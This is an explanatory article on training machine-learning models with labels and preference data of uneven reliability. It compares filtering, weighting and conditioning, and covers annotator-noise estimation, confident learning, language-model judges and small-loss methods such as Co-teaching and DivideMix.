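# Filtering, Weighting or Conditioning: Training on Labels and Preferences of Uneven Reliability

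## Labels of uneven reliability and three ways to train on them

A machine-learning model learns what a good output is from a supervision signal. The signal may be a label on an example ("this message is abusive"), a demonstration that a person wrote, a numerical score, or a judgement that one answer is better than another. Paid annotators and other models supply many of these signals. Some are wrong because the annotator was tired, misread the task or clicked through it to collect the fee, or because the model that produced them was weak.

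Developers often have some idea of which labels are reliable, and they can record it as a reliability score, which is a number or grade for each label or example. There are three common ways to use these scores in training. Filtering removes every example whose score falls below a threshold. Weighting multiplies each example's training loss (the penalty for failing to predict its label) by a number that reflects the example's estimated worth. Conditioning gives the model the score as an extra input so that it learns how good labels differ from bad ones, and the developer then inputs a high score when using the model to get outputs like the good labels. Which method works best depends a good deal on how the labels went wrong.

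### Kinds of error

Label noise is the difference between the labels in the training data and the correct ones. Under symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability. Under class-dependent noise, the probability depends on the correct label. For example, annotators may often label a husky "wolf" but rarely label a cat that way. A noise transition matrix, with one row for each true class, fully describes these errors. Under example-dependent noise, the error rate can also vary with the input. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason for studying it, which is that hard, ambiguous or degraded examples are mislabeled more often than easy examples of the same class. Some papers name these types differently. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), noise "at random" depends on the class, and only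 noise "completely at random" is independent of both class and input.

Labels with the same overall error rate can do very different amounts of damage. If annotators flip 20% of yes-or-no labels at random, the correct answer is still the more common label on every kind of question, and a model with enough data will rank it first. A developer who knows the transition matrix can also remove the bias from class-dependent noise by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the matrix, as Kimura and Hino (2024) describe in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Example-dependent noise is harder to correct. For yes-or-no labels, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that the chance of a true yes being labeled "no" and the chance of a true no being labeled "yes" add up to less than one at every input, not just on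 average. Labels that are 90% right overall can still be mostly wrong on one rare kind of question, where more data only makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and momentary lapses. Chew and colleagues fitted this model to 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, written down their reasons, and reviewed the pooled answers two months later. All three components appeared, and items varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p))), against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for trials. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, which they estimate raises the error rate from roughly 6% to 35%.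 This effect should be discounted somewhat, because they derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

They then counted an error whenever an annotator later rejected their own answer, rather than whenever a label differed from the consensus. The variation between items nearly vanished (0.05) and the variation between annotators rose to 1.19, though four annotators are too few to estimate that figure precisely. Whether the dataset's errors seem to come from hard examples or uneven annotators therefore depends on the standard of correctness.

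Annotator-dependent noise means error rates that differ from person to person. The extreme case is spam, which is labels that carry no information about the input because someone clicked at random or always chose the quickest option. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, also includes labels that annotators choose strategically to maximise their pay. Evidence in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that a developer could not remove most of the errors by dropping a few bad annotators. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of language-model responses, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. Some of these gaps may be justified, since similar prompts are not identical, but they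 are too common to blame on a careless minority.

Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve "annotation error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. They distinguish this from human label variation, in which people give different answers because the item is ambiguous or the question is one of taste or values. Both lower a reliability score that measures agreement with the majority. Errors also differ in severity. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that on an ordered scale, a label one step away from the right one usually does little harm. A simple count of errors still gives it the same weight as any other mistake.

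### Wrong labels and poor inputs

"Low quality" can describe the label or the input, and the two call for different treatment. If a sharp chest X-ray of a healthy patient is labelled "pneumonia", training on it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. If an X-ray is blurred but its label is correct, perhaps because a later test confirmed the diagnosis, it gives the model a correct example, which is useful if clinics will keep sending blurred images. A developer who discards such images will deploy a model that hasn't been trained on blur.

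In practice the two problems tend to occur together. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses a blurry X-ray as its example of example-dependent noise because doctors are more likely to mislabel it. Chew and colleagues list poor resolution, hidden objects and cluttered scenes among the causes of error in image labelling. A filter aimed at wrong labels will therefore tend to remove hard inputs as well, including those with correct labels.

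Poor inputs and wrong labels are harder to separate with language models, because the text that the model learns to produce is itself the label. In question-and-answer data, a misspelt question is a poor input and a false answer is a wrong label. But when a model trains on raw documents, it predicts each word from the words before it, so every word serves as both input and label. Evidence that a model gains or loses from "low-quality data" may therefore be weak evidence about the effect of wrong labels, and vice versa, so it is worth checking which of the two an experiment varied.

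### Preference pairs and the models that learn from them

Chat assistants are trained largely on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A reward model learns from these pairs to give each response a score r. Developers usually build this model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number.

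The standard link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. After fitting the reward model, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing greatly from the initial model.

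Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. It exploits a mathematical fact about the language model that strikes the best balance between reward and closeness to a reference model. For that model, the reward of a response equals a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that applies directly to the language model:

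loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]),

where A is the preferred response, π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model.

A wrong preference label swaps A and B and pushes the model in the opposite direction. The Bradley–Terry model already expects some swaps, though. When two scores lie 0.4 apart, it predicts that 40% of judgements will favour the lower-scoring response. This creates an ambiguity: if careless annotators pick a much better response only 60% of the time, plain training concludes that the two responses are nearly tied. (Variants with a separate reliability parameter for each annotator try to tell these cases apart.)

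Estimates of label noise vary widely across public preference datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in HelpSteer, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP. The SHP figure is hard to accept as a plain error rate, because randomly flipping nearly half of the labels would leave almost no information about which response is better.

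Such estimates probably include some honest disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed over which response was better in 39% and 24% of pairs, even after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. When the researchers examined samples by hand, more than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt that left the task open. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement was only 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, a developer who treats every minority vote in these datasets as noise probably discards mostly sincere opinions.

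### The three objectives in one notation

Let example i have an input xᵢ, a recorded label yᵢ (right or wrong) and a reliability score qᵢ. In plain training the loss on the example is

ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the model assigns, and training minimises the sum of these losses. Filtering and weighting both minimise

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ.

Weighting allows wᵢ to be any non-negative number. Filtering is the special case in which wᵢ is 1 if qᵢ reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

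Conditioning leaves all the weights at 1 and changes the prediction task:

ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ).

The model now learns which label goes with an input at a given quality level q. To get predictions, the developer sets q to "good" and uses p(y | x, good). For a language model, q is usually a quality tag, a short text or token placed before the example. The same substitutions work for preference pairs, with the reward-model loss or the DPO loss as ℓᵢ.

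Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) set out all three methods for one task in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model scored some 100,000 responses, and they shifted and rescaled the scores to centre them on zero. For filtering, they kept only the responses that scored above zero. They weighted each response by exp(score/5), so a response at +2.5 counted about 2.7 times as much as one at −2.5. For conditioning, they put the score in the prompt during training and asked for a score of 5.0 when using the model, although most training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

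Given enough data, a flexible enough model trained on the weighted loss learns to predict the weighted share of "yes" labels for each kind of question. A label's weight therefore matters only relative to the weights of other labels on similar questions. With conditioning, the model learns a separate share for each level of label quality.

### An example with careful and careless raters

Suppose a model has to answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes". The training set has 1,000 labels on ordinary questions. Careful raters, who are right 95% of the time, gave 600 of them, and careless raters, who are right 60% of the time, gave the other 400. There are also 100 labels on questions in a dialect, all from careless raters, who are again right 60% of the time. Half of each batch concerns questions whose true answer is yes, raters err equally often in both directions,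 and the model can tell from the wording which questions are alike. For a question whose true answer is yes, the methods teach the model to say "yes" with these probabilities (for conditioning, with the tag set to "careful"):

| Method | Ordinary question | Dialect question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Filtering out careless raters | 0.95 | no labels left |
| Weighting by log-odds | 0.92 | 0.60 |
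| Conditioning, every combination separate | 0.95 | undetermined |
| Conditioning, tag shifts the log-odds | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Conditioning, tag scales the log-odds | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the ordinary questions whose answer is yes, careful raters gave 300 labels, 285 of them right, and careless raters gave 200, 120 of them right. Plain training uses all 500 labels and learns a probability of 405/500, or 0.81, for yes. Its top answer is correct, but a language model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong 19% of the time. Filtering keeps only the careful raters' labels and learns 285/300, or 0.95.

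The weights in the third row are the log-odds that each kind of rater is right, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates a 1982 result from voting theory by Nitzan and Paroush, that combining votes with these weights gives the fewest errors possible if voters err independently, their accuracies are known and both answers are equally likely beforehand. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for pooling yes-or-no answers from several language models. In such a vote, one careful rater outvotes seven careless raters who all disagree with that rater, but loses to eight. This guarantee does not apply when the same numbers weight a training loss, because there they only average two frequencies, here to 0.92, instead of combining several votes on one question.

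Despite that dilution, weighting has the advantage of using more labels than filtering. The effective sample size measures this advantage as the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision as the weighted set. The usual formula, which appears in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025), divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 ordinary labels, it gives about 706, compared with 600 for filtering and 1,000 for plain training.

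The figure overstates the benefit of weighting. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, states that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here they are closely related, because the labels with high weights are right more often. For the questions whose answer is yes, a direct calculation gives a standard error of 1.26 percentage points with filtering, 1.19 with weighting and 1.58 with plain training. The careless labels are so noisy that using all 500 labels equally is less precise than using only the 300 careful ones. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) makes the broader objection that the formula uses only the weights. It therefore takes no account of bias or of the quantity being estimated, and can give a good result when the bias is large. In this example, weighting lowers the standard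 error by 0.07 points compared with filtering but moves the answer 3 points away from that of the careful raters, so filtering is better. With a hundredth of the data in the same proportions, the standard errors would be 12.6 points with filtering and 11.9 with weighting, and weighting would be slightly better.

The dialect questions are where the methods really part. Filtering leaves no labels on them, so the model's answers depend entirely on how well it generalises from ordinary questions. Weighting has no effect: all 100 labels have the weight 0.41, which cancels, and 30 "yes" labels out of 50 make 0.60 whatever the weight is. (In a real network, where all questions share parameters, low weights would also reduce the influence of the dialect labels relative to the ordinary ones.)

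Conditioning also has a gap, because no training example pairs a dialect question with the tag "careful". On ordinary questions, a model that treats every combination of question and tag separately learns both 0.95 for careful raters and 0.60 for careless ones. For dialect questions tagged "careful", the training data fit any answer equally well, so a model's answer depends on how it generalizes the tag from ordinary questions.

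Suppose the tag can only add a constant to the log-odds of "yes". Changing the tag from careless to careful should raise the log-odds from 0.41 to 2.94 when the true answer is yes, and lower them from −0.41 to −2.94 when it is no. No constant can do both, and because the two cases are equally common, the best-fitting constant is zero. The tag then has no effect on the model's predictions, and even the ordinary questions fall back to 0.81.

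If the tag multiplies the log-odds instead, one factor works for both cases. The model learns a factor of 2.944/0.405, or about 7.3, from the ordinary questions. Applied to the dialect questions, that factor turns log-odds of 0.405 back into 2.944, a probability of 0.95. GLAD, a model that estimates annotators' ability and items' difficulty together, has the same structure. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) explains that GLAD makes the log-odds of a correct label the product of the annotator's expertise and the item's easiness.

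The step to 0.95 assumes that quality multiplies the log-odds by the same factor on dialect questions as on ordinary ones. In this example, that means assuming careful raters would have been right on 95% of the dialect questions, which we can't test with these data because no careful rater saw any. Other assumptions are just as natural. In the older Rasch model, which *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) discusses beside GLAD, the chance of a correct response depends on ability minus difficulty. The two models agree if careless raters are right on 60% of dialect questions, as they are here. If the figure were 55%, the product rule would predict 81% accuracy for careful raters and the difference rule 94%.

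Scaling also magnifies errors in the labels. If careless raters were right about the dialect only 45% of the time, the factor of 7.3 would take the probability of "yes" from 0.45 down to 0.19. This is plausible, because Xu and Jurgens review several studies in which annotators' political or racial attitudes are associated with their judgements of toxicity, including their ratings of African American English. Even a careful rater can be biased. Chance matters too, because only 50 labels are on dialect questions whose answer is yes. If 27 of them had been "yes" instead of 30, the model would have learned 0.76, and with 33 it would have learned 0.99. A developer who plans to rely on conditioning would benefit from first buying a few dozen careful labels on the dialect questions.

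## Estimating how reliable each label is

Filtering, weighting and conditioning all need a reliability score, and mistakes in the score carry over into training. A score can describe an annotator or a single label. An annotator's error rate is easier to estimate because it averages over many labels, but it gives that person's best and worst work the same score.

### Check questions, agreement and metadata

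The most direct method is to mix in check questions with known answers and count how many each annotator gets right. The main expense is the answer key. *SynthAVE* (2026) makes the usual distinction between "gold" labels, which are verified by experts and nearly always right but expensive, and "silver" labels, which come from consensus or a very reliable automatic procedure and contain occasional errors. A small set of check questions gives an imprecise estimate. An annotator who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Narrowing it to five points either side takes about 250 questions. Check questions also need clear answers, so they don't measure well how someone handles hard items, and annotators who learn to recognise them may answer only those carefully.

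Agreement between annotators needs no answer key, but every extra label costs as much as the first. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is common. Two people who each answer "no" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which is 0 for these two. No measure of agreement can detect a mistake that most annotators share, and all of them count honest minority opinions as errors. The necessary records are often missing as well. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) found 45 machine-learning papers that had collected their own human labels, and 31 of them did not report how many people labelled each item.

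Metadata such as the annotator's identity, the time taken and the annotator's stated confidence are easy to record during labelling but hard to reconstruct later. They are most useful when they describe individual labels. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) compared two relabelled versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. CIFAR-10H has metadata for each label, whereas CIFAR-10N has only averages over batches of images. Methods that use this privileged information (information available during training but not when the model is used) clearly helped on CIFAR-10H but hardly at all on CIFAR-10N.

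Metadata such as response time and stated confidence are only indirect evidence of a label's quality. A fast answer may come from an expert or from someone clicking at random, and an annotator who has misread the instructions can be both slow and confident. A developer therefore needs some trusted labels to find out how these signals relate to accuracy.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and the annotators' error rates together, using only overlapping labels. The full algorithm gives each annotator a confusion matrix, the probability of each label for each true class. The example below simplifies this to one accuracy per annotator and treats "yes" and "no" as equally common.

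Suppose A, B and C answer ten yes-or-no questions:

| Questions | Labels | Chance the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | All agree | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 6–7 | A and B against C | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 8–9 | A and C against B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | B and C against A | 0.64 | 0.28 |

1. **Guess the true labels.** The usual starting point is the majority vote.
2. **Estimate the error rates.** A matches the majority on nine questions out of ten, and B and C on eight each, so their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8.
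3. **Re-estimate the labels.** On question 10, the probability of these three labels is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 if B and C are right, and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 if A is right. The majority answer therefore has a probability of 0.064/0.100, or 0.64.
4. **Repeat, using these probabilities as fractional credit.** B now earns 0.99 for each unanimous question, 0.90 for each of questions 6 and 7, 0.10 for each of questions 8 and 9, and 0.64 for question 10. B's accuracy falls to 0.76, and so does C's. A's is 0.89.

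Over the next three rounds, the majority's estimated chance of being right on question 10 falls to 0.55, 0.51 and 0.48, and it eventually settles at 0.28. The final estimated accuracies are 0.95 for A and 0.72 for B and C, so the algorithm overturns the vote. This happens because A agrees with each of the others on seven questions, while B and C agree with each other on only six. Ten questions are far too few for a reliable estimate. Removing one of the unanimous questions would raise A's estimated accuracy to 100%.

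Step 3 is the log-odds-weighted vote described in the previous section, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that this step achieves the best possible error rate once the confusion-matrix estimates are good enough. In practice, *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version of the method to a model's repeated readings of pathology slides and, without any true labels, recovered the model's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle.

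The algorithm assumes that each item has one true answer and that, given that answer, the annotators make errors independently. *Crowdsourcing Without People* (2025) adds that the annotators should all have the same information. The first assumption fails for questions of taste and for graded scores. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, sorting items into one class per rating leaves an error that more data can't remove, and a plain average of the scores may be more accurate.

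The method also needs enough annotators. With only two, a single rate of agreement can't determine two separate accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as annotators, so it took its starting error rates from 400 trusted human labels and added a prior assumption that the models were usually right.

### When annotators share a mistake

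Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C have misread the instructions in the same way. B and C always agree with each other, and their answer is right 70% of the time, so they win every vote. If A's errors are independent of theirs, A agrees with them on 66% of questions (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Dawid–Skene then estimates that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 66% accurate. More rounds don't change these estimates, because they fit the data perfectly. Only outside evidence, such as check questions on the point that B and C misread, would reveal the problem.

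Hard items can lead even people who have never met to make the same mistakes, and language models have further reasons to err together. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation ρ of about 0.44 under the standard formula for correlated votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

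Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they came from the same developer, but also if they were more accurate. When *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* kept only the best judge from each of seven model families, the number of effective votes fell slightly, to 1.93. Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote on one of the four datasets. On three of them, the best single judge beat every method of combining the nine, so a developer with some trusted labels may do better by using them to find that judge.

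### Merging labels or keeping them all

A developer with several labels per item can merge them into one or train on every raw label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed this choice for yes-or-no questions. In their model, m annotators label each item, and all of them share the same true boundary between "yes" and "no". The chance that an annotator says "yes" depends on how far the item is from the boundary, along a curve that may differ between annotators. The developer has to assume some curve in order to train, usually the logistic one. In the standard case, the variance of the estimated boundary changes with m as follows:

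| Assumed curve | All raw labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Falls as 1/m | Falls as 1/√m |
| Wrong | Levels off | Falls as 1/√m |

With 25 labels per item and the right curve, using the raw labels cuts the variance by a factor of about 25, and majority voting cuts it by about 5, ignoring constants. Majority voting loses information because it turns both a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split into a plain "yes". As the number of labels per item grows, only items very close to the boundary still have uncertain merged labels, and these items show where the boundary lies.

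If the assumed curve is wrong, training on raw labels also fits the model to the wrong probabilities. This mismatch adds variance that shrinks with more items but not with more annotators per item. Majority voting is less sensitive to the mismatch because it mainly requires annotators to be right more often than not on every item. Neither method can correct the labels for a kind of question that most annotators get wrong.

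Merging also changes the model's confidence. If 60% of annotators would say "yes" to a question, a majority of 25 annotators will say "yes" about 85% of the time, and a model trained on majority votes learns 0.85. This overstates the chance that a single annotator would say "yes", but it may be a reasonable degree of confidence in the answer if the question has one true answer and the annotators err independently.

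A middle course is to estimate each annotator's skill first and then train on the raw labels using those estimates. Cheng and colleagues show that this restores the 1/m rate if the skill estimates converge to the true values and skill multiplies the log-odds, as in the last row of the previous section's table.

Their experiments favour raw labels, with some qualifications. On 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels, training on all the labels gave lower error and better-calibrated probabilities. The researchers counted errors against the annotators' own labels, so this result is about predicting annotators rather than identifying birds. On CIFAR-10H, training on all the labels made little difference overall, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, but it helped on 441 images where they agreed less. In a simulation, raw labels did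 best, followed by Dawid–Skene and then majority voting, but the researchers generated the labels from the same kind of model that they fitted.

Raw labels are the better choice for a developer who has many labels per item and a well-tested model of the annotators. Majority voting is safer when nobody knows how the annotators err. With only three labels per item, the rates in the table are a weak guide, and trying both methods on a small trusted set is worthwhile.

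### A model's own loss and confidence

Many datasets have only one label per item, so developers cannot measure agreement between annotators. They can instead train a model on the noisy labels and look for labels to which it assigns low probability. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that still has a high loss early in training is suspect. Recording these losses adds almost no computation to a training run.

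Confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) presented in *Confident Learning*, uses predictions on held-out data to estimate how often each class is mistaken for another. The developer splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others, so that no model has memorised the labels it is checking. The method then has three steps:

1. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold. It might be 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog".
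2. Count each example towards the class whose threshold its predicted probability reaches, or the most probable such class if there are several. An image labelled "fox" to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.9 for dog counts as a dog mislabelled "fox".
3. Scale the counts up to the number of labels. If 500 images have the label "fox", and 300 count as foxes, 100 as dogs and 100 as neither, the estimate is that a quarter of the 500, or 125, are really dogs.

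A separate threshold for each class corrects for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes class-dependent noise. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, it finds exactly the mislabeled examples if the predicted probabilities are accurate enough.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 after switching 20% or 40% of the labels in this class-dependent way. The default version found 84–91% of the errors, but 22–33% of the labels it flagged were correct. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they checked by hand 500 images flagged by another version of the method and found a real problem with 58%. Some of these problems were images showing several objects, or classes that overlapped, rather than wrong labels. On Amazon reviews, the method used a simple text classifier and flagged sarcastic one-star reviews, including "Just what the world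 needs, more generic r&b."

Tests with random errors make methods for finding wrong labels look better than they are. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) let each method flag as many labels as there were errors, so the share of errors it missed equals the share of its flags that were wrong. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped uniformly at random, the best method missed 7% of the errors. On real errors, the lowest share missed was 23% for a version of CIFAR-10N with 9% of labels wrong, 28% for Clothing1M (photographs of clothes from the web) and 33% for Food-101N (photographs of food). The amount of noise also matters, since the best method missed only 13% of the errors on a version of CIFAR-10N with 40% of labels wrong.

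No method was best everywhere, but one was consistently near the top. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all of training, then compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. Pickler and colleagues used the default version of confident learning to set the number of Food-101N labels to flag. It missed 68% of the errors, while the averaging method missed 40% with the same number of flags.

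All these methods fail when most labels on some kind of question are wrong in the same way. The model learns the mistake and gives the wrong labels a low loss, so the methods flag the few correct ones instead. Correct labels on rare or difficult examples often have a high loss too.

### Language-model judges

A developer can also cheaply ask a language model to grade each example. The 21 judge models that Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested in *Reliability without Validity* had list prices of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, reading 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15 to $500, plus a little for the verdicts.

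A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, the 21 judges picked it 65–96% of the time, and the newest models generally did best. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences between chatbot responses, the judges agreed with the experts on 79–85% of the pairs that the experts had not called ties. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well it will do on another task.

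Norman and colleagues also report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and attribute the gap between kappa and raw agreement to chance agreement. Chance explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties, which the raw agreement figures leave out, probably explain much of the rest.

Consistency is a poor test of a judge. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when run again, but they favoured responses in one position, with win rates 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Showing each pair in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of judgements. The two judges had almost no preference for longer responses, although earlier models were often criticised for having one.

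Stronger judges have appeared since that test, but a better model can't make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges of increasing strength with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on good cases and accuracy on bad cases, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.575, 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and at least 0.775 with it. Developers who want to score training examples for factual accuracy should therefore give the judge the sources too.

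A judge's ratings may also depend on writing style. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. A Qwen judge reversed the order, rating the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. A filter based on those ratings would have removed the reviews that experts liked best. The same judge's ratings of whether a review covered the expected papers did correlate moderately with the experts' ratings, at 0.55.

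Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when bad labels are rare. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a judge flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 labels, it flags 80 wrong and 90 correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends including these two rates in the analysis instead of treating the judge's verdicts as the truth. A developer can estimate both by running the judge on a few hundred examples from the same dataset whose labels have been reliably checked, if enough of those labels were wrong.

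## Filtering: discarding the labels judged bad

The judge in the previous example flagged 80 of the 100 wrong labels in a set of 1,000, along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. Filtering out all 170 would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.4% (20 wrong labels out of 830), but would also discard a tenth of the correct labels.

The developer then has to decide how long to train on what remains. Training for fewer steps saves computation. Repeating the remaining examples keeps the run at its original length, but each repetition helps less than the last. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier research in which returns diminished after about four passes through the same text. If the filter keeps a tenth of the data, a run of the original length takes ten passes, and each pass makes the model more likely to memorise the wrong labels the filter missed.

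### The small-loss rule

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses the early-training losses described above to filter labels during training. Two networks with different random starting values receive the same batch of examples. Each selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on those. The share they drop rises from near zero to the assumed noise rate over the first ten passes, so that they drop the suspect labels before memorising them.

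The exchange matters because a single network that kept a wrong label would fit it, give it a lower loss and so keep it again. A second network makes somewhat different mistakes, so it discards some of the wrong labels that the first would keep.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Han and colleagues replaced half the labels at random. Plain training ended at 66% accuracy and Co-teaching at 91%. With only 20% random noise, Co-teaching reached 97.3%, while a method that corrects the loss with an estimated noise transition matrix reached 98.8%. They also gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, which developers rarely know.

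Stopping training early can achieve much the same thing. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested both approaches on images of nine kinds of tissue. With 50% random noise, plain training reached 93.0% when accuracy on an equally noisy validation set peaked, and Co-teaching reached 87.7%. By the end of training, the plain network had fallen to 52.3% and Co-teaching only to 82.8%. Co-teaching did better even with early stopping when the researchers gave images the wrong labels that a trained model scored as most plausible, reaching 89.6% against 76.3% for plain training. These are averages of three runs on one dataset, but they suggest that the small-loss rule is most useful when errors depend on the example.

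The rule doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the network has yet to learn. Suppose 900 images show a common disease and 100 show a rare one, and 20% of the labels in each group name the other disease. A network that has so far learned only to answer "common" has a high loss on all 260 images labelled "rare", 80 of which are labelled correctly. If the developer drops 200 of these 260 images because the noise rate is 20%, about 62 of the dropped images will have correct labels. The 20 rare images wrongly labelled "common" all stay, because their loss is low.

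Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) instead keeps an example if the model's confidence in its label grows faster than its confidence in any other class. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) counts the model's wrong predictions on each example over training, a measure that stays useful even after the network has fitted the noise. Both use the model's behavior throughout training rather than at a single point, as does the averaging method that performed consistently well in Pickler and colleagues' tests.

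### Dropping the label but keeping the input

A wrongly labelled image is still a perfectly good image. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, built a method on this observation:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the data.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to each network's losses. The probability that a label is clean is the probability that its loss belongs to the lower curve.
3. Keep the labels whose probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and treat the other examples as unlabelled. As in Co-teaching, each network trains on the other's selection.
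4. Blend each remaining label with the network's own prediction, giving the label more weight the more likely it is to be clean. Give each unlabelled image the average of both networks' predictions as its label, and train on everything.

The method had trouble with class-dependent noise. If many deer are labelled "horse", the networks learn the mistake during step 1 and nearly all losses fall towards zero, so the two curves no longer separate. Li, Socher and Hoi reduced the problem by penalising confident predictions in that step.

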